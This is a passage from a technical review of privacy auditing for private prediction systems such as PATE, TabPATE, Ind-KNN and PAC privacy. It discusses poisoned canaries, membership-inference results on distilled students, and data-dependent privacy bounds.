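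At a proved epsilon of 10, the filter sharply reduced the audit's lower bound. For a blank image on MNIST, the bound fell from 3.71 to 0, or from 4.01 to 0.09 with 500 models per side. For ClipBKD images, it fell to 0 on both image datasets. For a mislabelled MNIST image, it fell from 2.45 to 0.69. In the main tests on images, the filter reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. But when minority groups made up 0.5% of a dataset of coloured digits, it removed every one of their records.

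Modi and colleagues then tried to defeat their own filter by optimising a mislabelled image to keep its gradient below the filter's threshold. The filter had been removing such images after about six of the 100 passes, and the best optimised version lasted about 17. The changes also made the image a weaker canary. Without the filter, the audit's result was 1.96 with the optimised image and 2.45 with the original, and with the filter it was 0 and 0.65.

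Attackers who could set gradients directly did much better. One attack planted 500 copies of a canary with gradients just below the threshold. The lower bound for the whole group was 27.26 both with and without the filter. This is about the highest bound an audit can reach under the Gaussian assumption with 200 models per side and no errors, so the attack probably made no mistakes in either case.

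Another attack exploited the filter. It used 500 canaries that pushed the model in one direction and 600 weaker ones that together pushed it equally hard in the other. Without the filter, the two groups largely cancelled out and the lower bound was 4.43. The filter removed the stronger canaries, leaving nothing to offset the weaker ones, and the lower bound rose to 27.26. These figures are for groups of hundreds of canaries, so they don't contradict the proved epsilon of 10 for one record. The attack also depends on knowing the filter's settings. When Modi and colleagues tried to reproduce it with real inputs, they couldn't control the size of the gradients well enough.

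They offer two explanations for the low results on single planted images: the filtered system may have a smaller epsilon than the proof can show, or researchers may need better tests to reveal its true epsilon. The experiments don't show which is correct. The filter targets the unusual records that auditors normally plant, so existing canaries are poorly suited to testing it. The only attempt to optimise a canary against the filter used the loss at the start of training in place of the loss at the end, because calculating the final loss would have meant tracing the canary's effect through all of training. The metagradient method of Boglioni and colleagues does this for ordinary training, so a stronger attack on the filter may be possible.

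Earlier defences, such as HAMP, have failed in this way. HAMP hid how confident a model was in its answers, but an attack that used only the predicted labels got past it. When Modi and colleagues reproduced this attack on HAMP, it detected 28.5% of mislabelled canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Against their own filter, in training without privacy noise, it detected only 0.95%. The filter therefore doesn't share HAMP's weakness, though it may have others.

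### A private student tested without poison

The second unsettled case involves a version of PATE for tables of data. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied models that read labelled rows, such as credit records, and predict the label of a new row without further training. They first measured how much an unprotected model leaks about the rows it reads. A passive attack, which only queries the target row and looks at the model's confidence, had a true-positive rate of 9.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the attacker also added 20 mislabelled copies of the target row, the true-positive rate rose to 75.4%.

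The size of the increase is uncertain. The paper's breakdown by dataset gives an average of 17.3% without poison, which would make the poisoned attack about four times as successful as the passive one, instead of nearly eight times. The effect also varied between datasets. On German credit records, 20 copies raised the success rate from 4.7% to 99.8%. On blood donation records, 5 or 10 copies lowered it from 1.1% to almost zero, while 20 raised it to 15%.

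TabPATE protects the rows by following the design of PromptPATE, except that the teachers vote on artificial rows instead of public data. The system can generate these rows from the permitted range of each column, without using private data. It then releases the labelled artificial rows as examples for a student model.

Wahdany and colleagues tested the student only with the passive attack, although the poisoned attack had been far more effective on unprotected models. On the German credit records, the passive attack had a true-positive rate of 10.9% at a false-positive rate of 1% against the unprotected model. Against the student, it did little better than guessing, whether the proved epsilon was 1 or 10.

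The privacy guarantee still holds if an attacker adds poison. At an epsilon of 1, it limits the true-positive rate to about 2.7% at this false-positive rate, so even the best poison could help an attacker only a little. At an epsilon of 10, the guarantee would allow an attacker to detect every member. The near-random result at that setting therefore depends on the attack used, and a test with poison could produce a different one.

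But the high detection rate on unprotected models may not carry over to the student, which never reads the private rows. The poison would have to make the target row affect the teachers' votes on artificial rows that the attacker didn't choose. A better test might also combine weak evidence from many released rows. Mitchell and colleagues did something similar for artificial text by training a second model on the released text and testing that model for the original canaries. Their test was more sensitive than an earlier attack based on how often pairs of neighbouring words occur in the released text.

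## Is low leakage on natural queries real protection or a weak attack?

Some of the low leakage on natural queries is real protection. When the teachers agree on an answer, it can reveal little about any single record, however well an attacker designs that record. On contested queries, the leakage depends on how reliably the record changes its teacher's vote, and Chadha and colleagues could measure this only for the records they tried.

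### What a perfect poison could achieve

We can distinguish real protection from a weak attack by asking how much would leak if a poisoned record changed its teacher's vote on every query in every training run. Suppose 200 teachers answer 1,000 natural queries, with noise of standard deviation 25 added to each vote count. The teachers split 110 to 90 on some queries and agree on the rest.

| Case | Total divergence at order 2 | Converted epsilon |
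|---|---|---|
| general bound, whatever the votes | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| perfect poison, 300 contested queries | 0.56 | 3.9 |
| perfect poison, 50 contested queries | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| weak poison (flip rate 1%), 50 contested queries | 0.000009 | about 0.01 |

The fall from 10.2 to 3.9 or 1.5 is real protection. No poison can remove it, because each record has only one vote and most of the votes aren't close. The further fall from 1.5 to 0.01 happens entirely because the poison is weak.

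The results of Chadha and colleagues show signs of both real protection and a weak attack. The data-dependent bound fell on natural queries, which is the better evidence of protection because the bound depends only on the votes and covers every change that one record could make to them. The exact divergence also fell, but it covers only the vote counts that a particular attack produces. A better poison might raise the exact divergence by changing votes on more queries or moving them to a label closer to winning, so the gap between the audit and the exact divergence may understate how much a stronger attack could gain.

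Chadha and colleagues point out that the largest exact divergence over all neighbouring vote counts would be a valid bound for any poison and any queries. With two labels, the worst case is a near-tie, and this bound would be about 64% of the general one. With ten labels, the search is much harder because there are about $10^{16}$ ways to divide 250 votes. Treating the labels as interchangeable still leaves several billion, each with up to 90 ways to move one vote. Chadha and colleagues considered this search intractable with their current method and did not attempt it. The bound would also describe the worst possible query, so it could not show how much natural queries leak.

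A much smaller search could put an upper limit on what any one record could leak through 1,000 particular queries with known votes. Across those queries, there are at most 90,000 ways to move a single vote, and the formula for the exact divergence gives the leakage of each. Adding up the largest value for each query gives the limit. A low total would show that the protection is real, at least for those teachers and queries. A high total would leave the question open, because one record might not be able to make all those changes at once. Chadha and colleagues don't report this total.

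### Traces of a record in unrelated answers

The weak-attack explanation is plausible only if a single record can noticeably affect a model's answers about other things. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that some ordinary records have this effect.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions. One attack tried to determine whether the teacher had been trained on a particular photograph of a red parrot. It used predictions on ten other images, without querying the parrot photograph, and was correct in 73% of cases. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot photograph gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

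To find such images, Jagielski and colleagues trained 4,000 models, with any given target in the training data of about half of them. For each target, they selected the ten queries on which the two groups of models differed most. They then looked at the score for the target's label, such as "bird", even when the query showed something else. Without these two choices, the attack did no better than guessing, and even with them it detected only 0.1% of members overall at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, so strong effects like the parrot's were unusual.

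PATE would hide much of this evidence. The teacher in these experiments released all its label probabilities without noise, whereas PATE releases one label after a noisy vote. If a red car's bird probability rises slightly, nearly every teacher still labels it a car, so the vote stays the same. The experiment shows that a record can influence predictions on unrelated natural queries, but not that this influence is strong enough to change votes.

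Jagielski and colleagues also added mislabelled copies of the targets to the teacher's data. This made the targets easier to detect both from the teacher directly and from its answers to other queries. But they didn't design the poison to affect those queries, and they left open whether a poison could increase leakage through a student in particular. Chadha and colleagues later posed a similar problem for private prediction.

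### Charging less when the teachers agree

A low audit result can't rule out a stronger attack, as with the canary filter of Modi and colleagues. Ruling one out takes a proof, and the data-dependent analysis by Papernot and colleagues already provides one that benefits from easy queries. For each query, the operator first limits the probability $\tilde q$ that the noise overturns the leading label $i^*$:

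$$\tilde q \le \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \ne i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The complementary error function, erfc, falls from 1 towards zero very quickly as the lead grows. A theorem then combines $\tilde q$ with the general bounds at two higher Rényi orders to give a bound for this query.

The data-dependent analysis can give a much lower epsilon than a standard composition theorem. On Glyph, a collection of computer-generated characters in 150 classes, it gave 0.84 for one series of answers, compared with 10.14 from the standard theorem.

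This analysis makes no assumption about where the records or queries come from. It counts little privacy loss for natural queries only because the teachers agree on them, and it counts more for any query they disagree on, no matter who asks it. However, the total depends on the private votes, so publishing it could leak private information. Papernot and colleagues therefore add noise to the published total, scaled to how much it could change on similar datasets. Accounting for this raised their estimates of privacy loss by less than 50%.

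Even when outsiders choose the questions, an operator can also limit what the system answers by refusing contested queries. On photographed house numbers, the screened version of PATE answered 3,098 queries with a total epsilon of 4.96, while the original version answered 1,000 with an epsilon of 8.19. The student was also slightly more accurate. Part of the improvement came from the change to Gaussian noise. Hostile queries still increase epsilon, even when the system refuses them, because the screening check itself adds to the total.

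### Charging each record separately

Private-kNN counts every answer against every record's privacy budget, although most records rarely vote. Ind-KNN, a later system described in *"Private Prediction Strikes Back!"*, counts only a record's own contributions against its budget and removes the record once that budget runs out.

For each query, every record above a fixed similarity threshold votes. The system releases a noisy count $K$ of these neighbours, then adds noise with variance proportional to $K$ to the votes. Each neighbour incurs a fixed privacy loss from the count, and a record whose vote has weight $w$ incurs a further loss proportional to $w^2/K$. A vote among 1,000 neighbours therefore causes a tenth of the privacy loss of the same vote among 100. Tracking privacy loss only for the voters wouldn't work if the system always took the nearest 200 records, because adding one record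 could then push another out of the vote.

Ind-KNN matched Private-kNN's 96% accuracy on 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries with an epsilon of 2.0 instead of 4.1. Its guarantee covers any sequence of queries, including ones an attacker chooses after seeing earlier answers. Natural queries only make each record's privacy budget last longer, because they spread the privacy loss over many records. An attacker who keeps asking about one record soon exhausts that record's budget, after which the record no longer affects the answers.

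This lets the operator prove that queries use less of the privacy budget when each involves few records, as natural queries often do. But it doesn't settle how much a poisoned record leaks, because the guarantee only limits each record's leakage to the full budget. It also has no direct equivalent in PATE, where every teacher votes on every query, so each query would use some of every record's budget.

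### Amplification from random partitions

PATE's random division of the data seemed to reduce the measured leakage, and Chadha and colleagues suggest that a proof might use it. This kind of randomness already improves the guarantees for private training. A record is harder to detect when the attacker doesn't know which training steps used it, an effect called privacy amplification.

Random allocation, which resembles a random partition, uses each record in exactly $k$ of $t$ training steps, chosen at random. Poisson sampling, the usual alternative, decides independently at each step whether to include the record. Che and Xu (2026) prove in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that, when the attacker tries to detect a record's presence, random allocation is at least as private as Poisson sampling with the same average rate at every integer Rényi order of 2 or more. This is because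 a record used in one step is less likely to appear in the others, so its appearances can't accumulate by chance. The comparison reverses for orders below 1.5 in long training runs, so an operator can't reuse the whole Poisson analysis.

*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) looks for a faster way to calculate the exact privacy guarantee. *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (Dong, Chen and Ozgur, 2025) also proves that privacy improves when each record updates only a random part of the model.

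These results don't carry over to PATE. In private training, the attacker has to search many noisy steps for the few that used the record, but in PATE all the teachers' votes go into the same count. A record that always controls its teacher's vote shifts that count by one whichever teacher receives it, so hiding the teacher's identity gives no protection. Proving amplification would require a limit on how often a record can change its teacher's vote across random partitions, and so an assumption about how the teachers learn, whereas the present proof allows any training method.

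The other difficulty is that PATE's partition stays the same for every query. Suppose a poisoned record works on only a share $f$ of partitions but changes every contested vote on those. Compared with a record that always works, the random partition can lower the total divergence at order 2 by at most $2\ln(1/f)$, or 4.6 when $f$ is 10%. For 1,000 contested queries with votes of 110–90, this cuts the leakage from 1.9 to 0.05. For 10,000 queries, the leakage falls only from about 19 to 14. The protection is substantial for the few labels a student needs, but it matters less as a long-running service answers more queries, unless the operator repartitions the data and retrains the teachers.

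### PAC privacy

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses a different definition of privacy, which makes fuller use of stable answers. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The definition assumes that the operator has a pool of records and trains on a secret random selection of them, in which each record has a 50% chance of being included. The guarantee limits how often an attacker who knows the whole pool can correctly guess whether a given record was selected.

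For each query, the operator calculates how much the answer would vary across the possible selections and adds noise accordingly. If the answer is a single number with variance $v$, and the operator allows it to leak at most $B$, the variance of the noise is $v/(2B)$, so an answer that is the same for every selection needs no noise. Leakage means mutual information, which is how much the answer reveals about the selection on average. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas used $B = 2^{-32}$, which makes the standard deviation of the noise about 46,000 times that of the answer, so a contested answer becomes almost pure noise.

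Attackers can combine answers and choose new queries in response to old ones. The operator therefore keeps track of how likely each selection would seem to someone who has seen all the answers so far, and adjusts the noise to those probabilities. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas prove that the leakage of $n$ answers is then at most $nB$, even for hostile queries. If an attacker guesses correctly with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + x$, where $x$ is small, the theorem implies

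$$2x^2 \lesssim nB .$$

For a million answers, $nB$ is about 0.00023 and $x$ is at most 0.0108, so the attacker is right at most 51.08% of the time. The system still classified 87.79% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

This guarantee does not depend on queries being natural. Poison should reduce accuracy rather than privacy, because a record that changed many answers would make them vary between selections, and the operator would add more noise. But unlike differential privacy, the guarantee hides only which records the operator selected from the pool, not who is in the pool. It is little help to a patient if being in the pool reveals a diagnosis.

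It also limits an average, so a total leakage of 0.00023 would permit a system that fully revealed one person's membership about once in 3,000 runs and otherwise revealed nothing. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas compare their result to differential privacy with $\epsilon = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, since both give the same limit on correct guesses. But that setting of differential privacy would allow such a complete disclosure at most once in 100,000 runs.

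PAC privacy gets its strength from an assumption about how the operator chose the training data, while a tighter guarantee for PATE on natural queries would need an assumption about the queries. Zhao, Saeidian and Oechtering (2026), in *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries*, show how a bound can depend gradually on an assumption. They study noisy sums of counts and assume that every category of record has at least some minimum probability. Their bound is tighter than the differential privacy bound and approaches it as the minimum falls to zero. A similar result for noisy votes could depend on the share of contested queries, but their proof doesn't cover releasing only the winning label.

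### When can an operator assume natural queries?

The standard definition of private prediction covers every possible way of choosing queries. A proof that assumed natural queries would give a weaker guarantee, valid only where the operator could enforce that assumption.

Training a student is the clearest case because the operator chooses the examples, but those examples must still come from a source that attackers can't write to. If an operator collects images from the web, an attacker could post many versions of one revealing image and wait for the operator to submit them. Jagielski and colleagues found that leakage rose when the student's data contained near-duplicates of the teacher's data, and noted that an attacker could plant such duplicates.

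The operator can also make the queries less typical by selecting among them. In one version of PATE, the teachers give a new label mainly when they clearly disagree with the student's current prediction. This saves privacy budget, but an audit on randomly chosen test images wouldn't reproduce that selection.

The operator of a public interface can't make users send only natural queries. Storing answers blocks exact repeats of a question, but a user could change one pixel each time, and the teachers would probably cast nearly the same votes, so the operator would have to recognise similar questions as well as identical ones. Reusing answers is still worthwhile because it uses no additional privacy budget. It allowed Ind-KNN to answer another 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries within the same budget.

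Private everlasting prediction avoids the problem by relying on natural queries for accuracy but not for privacy. Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023), in *Private Everlasting Prediction*, wanted a system that could answer questions forever. They proved that a system which learns only from its original training data can't escape the limits on private training, which for some simple tasks make learning impossible. Their system therefore also learns from the questions it receives, and works in rounds:

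1. The system divides its labelled data into parts and trains a classifier on each.
2. The classifiers answer queries by a private majority vote. The number of queries they can answer is roughly the square of the number of classifiers.
3. The system gives the queries from that round new, consistent labels and uses them as training data for the next round.

Natural queries usually produce a clear majority, which uses little of the privacy budget. If too many queries are contested, the budget runs out and the system fails. The privacy guarantee still holds for both the original data and the queries, even if an attacker chooses every query based on earlier answers.

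The system is vulnerable because hostile queries become training data. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024) warns that a few queries from outside the expected distribution might ruin the system for everyone else. Stemmer's version stays accurate on natural queries even when only a share $\gamma$ of all queries are natural. For a general classifier with a target error rate of $\alpha$, this multiplies the training data needed by roughly $1/(\alpha\gamma)$. With one natural query in ten and a target error of 5%, that is a factor of 200. For some simple kinds of classifier, the requirement grows much more slowly. Naor and colleagues suggest instead updating the system with fresh unlabelled data that the operator collects, so that users' queries never enter the training data.

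These systems are mostly theoretical, and the general construction is too slow for practical use. But they are safer if the queries turn out not to be natural, because the training data stays protected even though users may get wrong answers or none.

### What a student passes on

A student trained on natural queries can't reveal more about the private data than the labels do. Jagielski and colleagues found that, without noise, many of the teacher's records were almost as easy to detect through the student as through the teacher, even though the student never sees a private record and has to compress everything it learns into a new model. Distillation lowered the attack's average success but gave some of the most exposed records almost no protection.

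An attack on the student could work better than the paper's direct attack on the teacher's predictions for the student's training examples. Those predictions must contain at least as much information as the student, so the direct attack had failed to extract all of it. The paper suggests that training the student makes the information easier to find, because the student fills in the gaps between the examples. An audit of natural queries can therefore miss leakage because its poison is weak or because it analyzes the answers poorly. One way to check would be to train students on the released labels and attack those students.

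Later studies of language models agree that distillation alone is weak protection. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that no technique it tested stopped attackers from detecting the teacher's private records through the student, although smaller students often leaked less. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which the student writes its own text and learns from a teacher that can see private records. Tests based on fixed reference answers found little leakage, but tests on text the student generated revealed which records the teacher had seen.

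None of these results contradicts the guarantee for a PATE student, because its labels come from a noisy vote. But they mean an operator shouldn't expect the student to make up for labels that leak too much. If a better poison could make the labels on natural queries leak more, much of the extra leakage might reach anyone who can use the student.
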